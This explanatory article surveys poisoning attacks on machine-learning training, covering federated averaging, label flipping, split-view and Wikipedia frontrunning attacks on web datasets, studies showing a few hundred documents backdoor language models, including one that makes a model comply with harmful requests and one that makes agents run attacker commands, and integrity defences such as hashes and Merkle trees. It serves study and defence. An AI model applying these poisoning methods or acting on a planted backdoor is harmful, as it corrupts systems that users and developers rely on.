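# Poisoned Training Data in Multi-Party and Federated Training, and How GShield and Similar Monitors Try to Detect It

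## How several parties train one model, and where poison enters

A poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model during training, so that it works badly or makes mistakes the attacker chose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first such attacks to computer security, where one in 2006 targeted software that generated signatures of computer worms and another in 2008 targeted spam filters. The problem grows when several parties build one model together, because somebody has to accept contributions they cannot fully check. For instance, a company may buy training examples from outside, hospitals may train a shared model without showing one another their records, and volunteers may lend their computers to a common training run.

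Federated learning is the best-known arrangement of this kind. The parties keep their data and send only model changes to a coordinating server. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank as examples of its everyday use.

### How a model learns from examples

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training compares the model's answers with the correct ones and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Google's beginner lesson *Linear regression* describes training as a loop: calculate the loss, find the direction that reduces it, move the parameters a small amount that way, and repeat until the loss stops falling.

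Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts w times x. At the start, w is 1. The first training example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 6, so the model predicts 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so raising w reduces the error. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the error on this example drops to 5.76. If someone had changed the answer in the training data from 6 to −6, the slope would be +32, and w would fall by 1.6 to −0.6 instead. Training uses the same arithmetic whether the answer is true or false.

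The update is the change to the parameters, +0.8 or −1.6 here. A party in a joint training run usually takes many training steps before it reports anything, so Khan and colleagues define its update as the model it ends with minus the model it received.

### Three ways of contributing

The oldest way to contribute is to hand over a dataset. One party does all the training on examples from the others, which it may have paid for or collected from the web without their knowledge. The trainer can read every example, sees every gradient and decides who gets the finished model, while a supplier sees little beyond its own data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that a supplier also tends to get only one chance to influence the model, because it hands over the data before training begins and cannot change them later.

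In federated learning, each participant, called a client, trains on data that nobody else sees and sends an update to the server. The server can examine the updates unless the system uses secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that lets it see only their sum. Clients receive the current model in every round they take part in. An attacker who controls one client can therefore watch the model develop and, if the server keeps selecting that client, change tactics during training.

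In one variant, clients send predictions instead of parameters. Each client trains its model privately, runs it on the same public dataset and sends the outputs to the server, which combines them. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (2024) notes that an attacker then has no parameters to tamper with, and distorts the predictions instead.

The newest way comes from reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes a lot of computing, but they are short texts that are easy to send. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which each computer, or node, broadcasts questions, the correct solutions and its own generated answers in plain text. Every node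 then picks some of the shared answers, scores them itself and trains its own model on them. In a test with eight small models and no attackers, drawing half of the training answers from other nodes raised the total reward by 94% over training alone. Drawing three quarters from other nodes worked less well, partly because answers from weaker models made the stronger models worse.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) observe in *Hail to the Thief* that the usual scoring programs check only an answer's format and final result, but the resulting score rewards every word of the answer equally. A dishonest node can therefore put unwanted text in the middle of a correct solution, where it gets the same score as the solution, and honest models learn both.

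| Way of contributing | Who sees the data | Who sees the updates | Who sees the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a dataset | The trainer sees everything, each supplier only its own part | The trainer | The trainer, and anyone to whom it gives access |
| Training locally in federated learning | Each client sees only its own | The server, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates | The server, usually the clients, and the users of any device that carries it |
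| Sharing generated answers | All nodes see the questions and answers that others share | Each node sees only its own | Each node sees its own model, which may or may not be identical to the others |

The differences in the table also determine what a defender can inspect. A trainer who buys a dataset can at least look through it, but a federated server has only lists of numbers and must infer from them whether the data behind them were sound.

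### One round of federated averaging

The standard recipe for federated learning is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), a team at Google, introduced both the recipe and the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the available clients, often at random.
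2. It sends them the current model.
3. Each client trains that model on its own data, typically going through the data several times.
4. Each client sends back its result.
5. The server averages the results, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

Clients with more data count for more in the average. If client $k$ has $n_k$ examples, the participating clients have $n$ examples between them, $w_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$ and $w_{t+1}^k$ is what client $k$ makes of it, then

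$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t .$$

The two forms are equal because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, so averaging the clients' whole models gives the same result as adding their average update to the current global model, where $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$. The server has no access to the clients' examples, so in practice it relies on each client to report $n_k$ correctly.

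McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two small digit-recognition networks gave a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters. When both networks started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either of them. Every round therefore begins with the server sending out one common model. Averaging models this way took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a scheme in which clients report after each gradient step.

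The same paper mentions clients that "send corrupted updates", but treats them as beyond its scope. Suppose five clients have equal amounts of data. Four send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 for one parameter, and the fifth sends a corrupted update of −6. The mean is −0.4, so the parameter goes down, although the other four updates would have raised it by about 1. If nothing limits what clients may send, a single client can move a plain mean to any value. Robust aggregation rules address this weakness by combining updates in ways that limit the effect of a malicious minority.

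The effect of one bad client also depends on the size of the federation. Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are a million to ten billion phones or other devices, and the server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round. Any one device will probably take part at most once. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, typically between 2 and 100, and most of them take part in every round. If the −6 from the example is averaged with 999 honest updates of 1.0, the mean is still 0.993. A lone attacker in the cross-device setting therefore needs either an enormous update, which is easy to notice, or control of many devices, while one hospital in a group of five needs neither.

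A defending server can keep a record of how each organisation behaves, because organisations are identifiable and return each round. A typical cross-device system has no client identifiers and draws a new sample of clients each round, so the server can't build up a history for each client.

### Kinds of poisoning

Attacks differ first in what the attacker changes. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training examples or their labels, and training then proceeds normally on the corrupted data. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly, whatever data the client holds. Data poisoning is possible wherever there are training data, while model poisoning, according to NIST, is most common in federated learning and in supply-chain attacks, where a supplier of model technology inserts malicious code. Some attackers combine the two methods, and *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues,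 2025) classifies those attacks separately as "hybrid".

Khan and colleagues call an attacker who can only poison data much weaker than one who can send any update. This is right in terms of capability, because the second attacker can also send whatever update poisoned data would have produced. Avent and colleagues infer that an effective defence against model poisoning by an attacker who can see the model would also stop data poisoning. That is true if the defence withstands any update. But a filter that catches only crude model poisoning, such as the −6 above, may well miss a client that trained normally on false labels and sent, say, 0.7.

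Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse overall, while a targeted attack changes its behaviour only on particular inputs. Sources use the terms differently. Avent and colleagues use "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" as synonyms, Khan and colleagues treat backdoors as one type of targeted attack, and NIST lists the two side by side. Khan and colleagues' usage is the most convenient, since label flipping can also be targeted without a backdoor.

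Label flipping relabels examples of one class as another. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, give the example of a fish labelled as a dog. In the targeted version the attacker picks a source class $C_S$ and a target class $C_T$, and wants a model $f$ that behaves as follows on an input $x$ whose true class is $y$:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} C_T & \text{if } y = C_S \\ y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

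The attack leaves the images themselves unchanged. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect it. Suppose a model sorts images into ten equally common classes and gets 90% of each right. If the attack cuts accuracy on one class to 45%, overall accuracy falls by only 4.5 points, to 85.5%. A better measure is source-class recall, the share of examples of the attacked class that the model still classifies correctly.

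A backdoor is behaviour that the attacker plants in training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model gives the right answer for a clean input $X$ and the attacker's answer for $X + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ now stands for the trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. Avent and colleagues describe a model that labels green cars as birds whenever the mark is there. Tests on ordinary images will not reveal the fault, because those images lack the mark. NIST describes backdoor attacks as needing control over both the training data and the later inputs, since someone has to add the trigger to those inputs. The exception is a "semantic" backdoor, in which the trigger is a natural feature, such as the car being green, and the attacker never has to alter the input.

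Khan and colleagues also rank targeted attacks as much weaker than untargeted ones because targeted attacks affect only some inputs. But ranking attacks by number of errors is a poor guide to how much harm they do. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed-limit sign. An untargeted attack that ruins a model is also likely to show up in the first routine test.

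### Honest clients that disagree

Bad updates are harder to spot when good ones differ from each other, and real clients hold different kinds of data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food; a children's hospital and a heart clinic see different patients. Such data are called non-IID, and they pull the model in different directions even when every client is honest. If every client held a random sample of the same pool of data, the data would be IID ("independent and identically distributed"). Good updates would then look roughly alike, and a bad one would be fairly easy to spot. McMahan and colleagues state formally that under IID data the loss on one client's examples equals, on average, the loss on everyone's, while in the non-IID case it can be an arbitrarily bad approximation.

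Researchers rarely have access to real private data, so they simulate differences between clients' data by dividing a public dataset unevenly. They usually draw each simulated client's mix of classes, say 70% cats, 20% ships and 10% trucks, from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions. A parameter α controls how uneven the mixes are. Clients get nearly the same mix when α is very large, and each ends up with a single class as α approaches zero.

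Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) measured how differences between clients' data affect federated averaging in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. They divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. Training on the pooled data gives about 86% accuracy. In the most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached only 30.1%, even with no attacker. Adding momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' updates into the current one, at the server raised accuracy to 76.9%.

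Papers define α in two ways, so the same value can describe very different data. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so with ten classes α = 0.5 gives each class a weight of 0.05. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) also uses α = 0.5, which it calls severe, but gives the full 0.5 to every class. Two random examples from the same client belong to the same class about 70% of the time under the first convention and about 25% under the second, compared with 10% for perfectly even data. A defence that works at "α = 0.5" may therefore have been tested on either kind of data.

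The central difficulty in filtering updates is that honest and poisoned updates can both look unusual. A client that holds only pictures of ships will send an unusual update, and so will a client that has relabelled its ships as trucks. Sameera and colleagues designed GShield to address this problem. It learns the normal range of honest updates in early rounds and rejects later ones that fall outside it.

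### Comparing the directions of two updates

To say that an update is unusual, a server needs a way to compare it with others. Many filters, GShield among them, use cosine similarity, a number from −1 to 1 that says how closely two updates point in the same direction. For updates $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

where the numerator multiplies the two updates entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths.

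Suppose a model has two parameters, and two clients send the updates (3, 4) and (4, 3), each of length 5. Their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. Comparing (3, 4) with (−4, 3) gives 0, which means they are at a right angle, and comparing it with (−3, −4) gives −1, which means they point in opposite directions. Some papers compare gradients and others compare updates. After a single training step, both give the same result, because each update is the gradient times a negative number and the two sign changes cancel.

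Real models have far more than two parameters, so a much lower score can count as high. McMahan and colleagues used a network with 1,663,370 parameters to recognise digits. In a network of that size, two random directions will almost always have a similarity within a few thousandths of zero, so a similarity of 0.1 between two clients is already a sign that they are learning something in common.

Cosine similarity ignores length. The update (300, 400) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4), although it would move the model a hundred times as far. In the one-parameter, five-client example, −6 and −0.01 both have a similarity of −1 with the honest updates, but only −6 changes the mean substantially. A filter that checks only the direction of updates therefore needs a separate limit on their size.

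## Poison in third-party datasets: two experiments

The contents of some of the largest public datasets can change between the day someone checks them and the day someone trains on them, so Avent and colleagues' point that data suppliers cannot change their examples after handing them over does not hold for these datasets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an outsider with little money could use this to get false examples into ten such datasets. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could insert false examples and had studied only the consequences. The paper's prices and percentages describe the datasets as they were in 2022 and 2023.

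### Datasets made of links

Storing hundreds of millions of images is expensive, and republishing them can breach copyright or privacy. Many maintainers therefore publish only a list of image web addresses, each with a caption. Users run a program that downloads whatever is at each address. Outsiders cannot alter the published list, but whoever owns an address can change the image there at any time.

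An address can also change hands, because its domain name, the part that identifies the site, is leased for a short term, and anybody can register it if the owner does not renew. The new owner can then serve a different picture under the old caption to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer who compiled the list and the user who trains on it see different data.

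In 2022 they looked up the domains in each dataset and counted the images on those that had expired and were for sale. These are their figures for six of the datasets:

| Dataset (year of release) | Images, in millions | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
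| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

Even new datasets contain links to expired domains, though older ones contain more. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper. On that day, $1,000 would already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Collecting the links had taken nearly a year, and some of the earliest domains had expired before the release.

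For $60 a year, the figure usually quoted from the paper, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model that matches pictures with text. Attempts to make the model put a particular image in the wrong class succeeded 60% of the time. In a second test, attempts to make a safety filter treat a chosen image as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. These tests assumed a budget of $1,000, not $60. An attacker cannot edit the captions, so only images whose captions already suit the purpose are useful.

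This attack affects only people who download the images after the domain has changed hands, and it was unclear whether anyone still did. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, returning only an error message. They received about 15 million requests a month. To exclude web crawlers and other stray visitors, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains. By this count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

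They also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack, by looking for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. They found one in CC-3M, which belonged to a speculator and returned an advertisement. In LAION-400M, at least 175 million images had changed since the release, but none of the domains they examined looked malicious. This is only limited reassurance, because an attacker would need to alter very few images and could hide them among millions of harmless changes.

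### Snapshots of a site that anyone can edit

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because people train models on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month, rather than on the live site. Editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes, although the average is 2.5 hours because some bad edits last much longer. But if a false edit is on the page when it is copied, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor corrects the live page a few minutes later.

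To time such an edit, an attacker needs to know when the article will be copied. In 2022 the copying took most of a day and went through the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time for a given article to within about half an hour. They call an attack that exploits this "frontrunning". From records of past edits, they estimated that false edits could have entered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets because copying them takes less time and is more predictable.

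Carlini and colleagues calculated these percentages without making any edits themselves. They assumed the best possible timing and ignored Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on vandals, so they doubt that anybody could poison so much in practice. On the other hand, they assumed that the attacker makes only one attempt per article.

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three larger LAION lists) now come with a cryptographic hash of every image, a fingerprint that stops matching if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests in their logs. The check protects only users who turn it on.

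Three more datasets of links, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out after the first version of the paper, still without hashes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness in Wikipedia's snapshots. Carlini and colleagues proposed either copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect about 90% of them from a badly timed edit, or holding back each snapshot until editors had reviewed it. They report notifying Wikipedia but do not report that it adopted either idea.

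### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model they tried, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). This challenged the earlier assumption that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the danger seemed to shrink as models grew, because an attacker would need far more poisoned text.

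They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, using the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens of text per parameter. A token is a word or part of a word. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | 250 documents as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
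| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data and repeated each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

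At any given fraction of the way through training, all the models had processed the same number of poisoned documents, but the large ones had processed far more clean text. The backdoor still appeared at about the same stage in each model, most consistently with 500 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for another behaviour, switching from English to German, in an experiment that took less compute. They continued the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the openly available Pythia series, on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far, whatever the percentage. However, when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch (the group of examples behind a single training step), the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the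 model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data, and packing the examples together spreads them over fewer steps.

The third set of experiments examined fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, behaved similarly.

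Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that makes a model safe and useful. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also studied only a few behaviours and left open whether more complicated ones need more poison. Anthropic's summary limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the number 250 to the biggest commercial models is an extrapolation.

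### Harder backdoors need more poison

Work from 2026 has filled some of these gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive clean later training and make an AI agent do something harmful. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the pretraining text, to make the agents run a program of the attacker's choosing.

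The backdoor survived. With 0.1% poison and a common kind of file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command for 92.7% of the test prompts. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is generous to the attacker, though Hu and colleagues argue that a widely used agent does give an attacker many attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the success rate was only 10.5%. On comparable prompts without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and the poison did not lower their scores on ordinary tests.

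However, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is a lot of poison. Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text. The attack then worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run, despite using ten times as many poisoned documents as the gibberish experiment. The later clean training and the more demanding behaviour were both new in this experiment, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the difference.

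*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) examines one thing that can make a backdoor harder to plant, a trigger made of several strings that must all be present. With nine required strings, 10,000 examples were sometimes too few to plant the backdoor, and with ten, that number was usually too few. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will set off by accident may therefore have to supply much more data.

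The evidence on model size is mixed. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for an attack with a different aim. Its poison, placed in public discussions, used no trigger and shifted the model's preference towards one of two named things. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Larger models may be better at retaining a rare rule about a trigger but lose a general preference more easily during fine-tuning, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

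### Whether the count or the share matters

To separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data, an experiment has to vary the poisoned and clean data independently. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens throughout, so the number and the share always rose and fell together. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data independently. The backdoor was a hidden call to another piece of software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted it, even though 750 examples made up 49% of the data with the smallest clean set. Success was common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but it showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned data.

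The share of poisoned examples did matter for concealment. If they outnumbered the clean ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, and anyone testing it would notice. An attacker also needs clean data so that the model learns when not to misbehave.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model answer the prompt "Michael" in German without affecting other prompts. Qwen3-8B did not learn the backdoor properly from poisoned examples alone, even 100,000 of them. It did learn it from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, though 400 were not enough. Diluting the poison therefore strengthened the attack, up to a point. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the peak rate of German answers stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean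 data added, up to 400,000 examples.

The count is therefore the better guide to whether a backdoor takes hold, at least over the ranges tested. But the number needed varies by task. It was between 100 and 250 for gibberish, between 400 and 500 for answering Michael, about 1,000 for the hidden call and more than 10,000 for most attempts with ten trigger strings. "Near-constant" means that the number for a given task changes little as clean data are added.

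*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It analyses a single artificial neuron, a model small enough to solve exactly, to find how strong a trigger must be when a fraction π of the examples in one class is poisoned. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary between two classes, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can also learn a feature of its own, it becomes a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. In that case, if the poisoned fraction is 100 times smaller, the trigger must be about 3 times as strong instead of 10 times.

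The theory fits the 250-document result only loosely. The share of poison fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest to the largest model in the main series. According to the theory, the trigger would have to be roughly twice as strong to compensate, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. Large language models also learn more from each example than small ones, which may explain the remaining discrepancy.

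### A theorem about the share of parties

An older mathematical result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019) consider $m$ parties who contribute data to one model and an attacker who controls $k$ of them. A number $p$ between 0 and 1 limits how far the attacker may distort each contribution. At $p = 0$ the data are honest, and at $p = 1$ the attacker can choose any data an honest party could have sent.

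Now take any bad outcome, for instance that the finished model misreads one particular patient's scan, and let $\mu$ be the probability of this outcome without an attack. The theorem says that an attacker who picks the right $k$ parties can raise the probability to at least

$$\mu^{\,1 - pk/m},$$

apart from an error that more computing makes as small as desired.

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and the bad outcome has a 1% chance of happening without an attack. With $p = 1$, an attacker who controls one hospital can raise that chance to $0.01^{0.9}$, or 1.6%. Controlling two hospitals can raise it to 2.5%, five to 10%, and all ten to 100%. If the attacker has five hospitals but can distort their data only by half ($p = 0.5$), the chance is 3.2%. One party among a thousand can raise it to only 1.005%.

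The exponent comes from how the proof constructs the attack. On each of their turns, the attacker tries out possible contributions, simulates the rest of the training, and sends one for which the simulation ends badly. If they controlled every contribution, only runs with the bad outcome would remain, each $1/\mu$ times as likely as before. Controlling a share $q = pk/m$ of the contributions raises the probability of the bad outcome by a factor of at least $(1/\mu)^q$, from $\mu$ to at least $\mu^{1-q}$.

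The result holds for every learning method, including those with built-in defences, and the attacker never needs a false label. However, the theorem assumes a well-informed attacker who can generate data like everyone else's and track how each contribution affects the model. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a security guarantee should account for any information that might leak.

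This formula depends on the share of corrupt parties, not their number, so ten out of a hundred have the same effect as one out of ten. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, 250 documents did the same damage in 12 billion tokens as in 260 billion. The two results are compatible because the theorem sets a minimum for what the best attack can achieve, not a maximum. That minimum can be very low. If the poisoned share of the text, 0.00016%, is treated as the share of corrupt parties, and a clean model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering the trigger with gibberish, the theorem guarantees only that the best attack can raise that chance to about 1.00002 in a million. The real attack did much better and succeeded reliably. If the chance without an attack is exactly zero, the theorem guarantees no increase at all.

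The two attackers also differ. The one in the theorem has to send plausible data and succeed against any learning method, while Souly and colleagues could insert any text into the training data of one known type of model. Mahloujifar and colleagues expected attacks on specific learners to do better than their general bound.

Another probable reason extra clean data offer so little protection against a backdoor is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model has learned to produce after it. The poisoned share of the data should matter more in label flipping, because every correctly labelled picture of a fish counteracts the fish pictures labelled as dogs. The share certainly matters in federated averaging, where the server dilutes each client's update with everyone else's in every round.

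Limiting each supplier's share of the data is therefore a weak safeguard against backdoors. If a buyer takes a million documents from a hundred equal suppliers, each provides only 1% of the data. But one dishonest supplier still delivers 10,000 documents, 40 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

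## Verifying the integrity of a dataset

If capping each supplier's share offers little protection against backdoors, a buyer has to check the data. This means answering four questions, each of which needs a different tool.

| Question | Tool | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Are the bytes unchanged? | Cryptographic hash, or a Merkle tree for many files | Anything false that was already there at the time of hashing |
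| Who supplied them? | Digital signature | Dishonesty or carelessness on the part of the signer |
| Where did they come from, and what happened to them on the way? | Provenance record | False entries by whoever keeps the record |
| Is the content harmful? | Screening | Poison that looks like ordinary data |

Hashes, signatures and provenance records help verify a dataset's history. Screening is the only one of these tools that examines the contents of the examples, and it is by far the least reliable.

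### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing the input from "hello" to "Hello" changes the first eight digits from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. According to *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), such functions are secure because it is difficult to find two inputs with the same digest, and difficult to work back from a digest to an input that produces it. If a downloaded file's digest matches the one its publisher announced, the user can therefore be confident that the file is identical to the published one.

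This comparison is only as trustworthy as the announced digest. Someone who breaks into a website and replaces a file can also replace the digest posted next to it. A digital signature prevents this. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key.

1. The supplier computes the dataset's digest and signs it with the private key.
2. The user downloads the dataset and the signature, and computes the digest again.
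3. The user's software applies the public key to test whether the signature fits that digest.

An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered dataset. The user still needs to know that the public key belongs to the supplier. Sigstore, a system for signing software, handles this by tying signatures to login identities and recording them in a log that others can inspect.

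Strict checking also rejects images that have only been resized or recompressed, because those edits change the hash. Carlini and colleagues found about 2.9 million of CC-3M's images still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hashes, so discarding every mismatch would remove about 62% of the images still available.

### Merkle trees

If a dataset has only one digest for everything, a user needs all the files to check any of them. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the files separately and then combining the digests in pairs. For eight files it looks like this:

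```
                       root
               /                  \
          H1234                    H5678
         /     \                  /     \
      H12       H34            H56       H78
     /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4        H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Here H3 is the digest of file 3, and H34 is the digest of H3 and H4 joined. The root depends on all eight files, so the supplier only needs to sign the root.

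Suppose a user has file 3 and the signed root, and wants to know whether the file belongs to the dataset. The supplier sends three sibling digests: H4, H12 and H5678. The user then does the following:

1. Hash file 3 to get H3.
2. Join H3 and H4, and hash the result to get H34.
3. Join H12 and H34, and hash the result to get H1234.
4. Join H1234 and H5678, hash the result, and compare it with the signed root.

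If the two match, file 3 belongs to the dataset, and the user has confirmed this without looking at the other seven files. The proof stays short for large datasets because each extra digest doubles the number of files the tree can hold. A million files need 20 digests, and the 2.3 billion images of LAION-2B-en need 32. If the supplier corrects one of the eight files, it has to recompute only 4 of the 15 digests.

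The tree protects only what the supplier includes in its bottom row. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes a tree for sound recordings in which each bottom digest covers a recording's identifier, label and files, so changing a label changes the root. If the tree covered only the recordings, someone could relabel all of them without changing the root.

### Poison that was there before the hash

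Suppose file 3 is a picture of a fish, and the supplier labelled it as a dog before computing any digests. H3 is the digest of the mislabelled file, and the root depends on it. The supplier's signature on the root is genuine, and the three sibling digests correctly prove that the mislabelled file belongs to the dataset. The file passes every check because each check only compares the data with an earlier state of the same data.

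Dahme tested the effect of such labels using about 9,600 recordings of traffic at junctions in Melbourne, 84% of them of cars. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars made the trained model mistake 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 48 labels were only 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks available for training, so the result is less surprising than the 0.5% suggests.

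Dahme, the chief technology officer of an investment firm, goes too far in concluding that hashing and signing are the only reliable defences. One of the attackers in the paper is a compromised labelling company, whose false labels could arrive with a valid signature. The paper also notes that measuring accuracy for each class would reveal the label flipping, and this check requires no cryptography.

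### Checking data as they load

A dataset that passes its check on arrival can still change later, for instance if an intruder or a disgruntled employee gets into the storage. Gan and Ghodsi therefore want to verify data and models every time someone uses them. This is slow on an ordinary processor, which can take up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Some newer systems also bypass the ordinary processor by loading data from storage directly into the memory of the GPU, the chip that does the training. Their system, Sentry, does the hashing and checks the signatures on the GPU.

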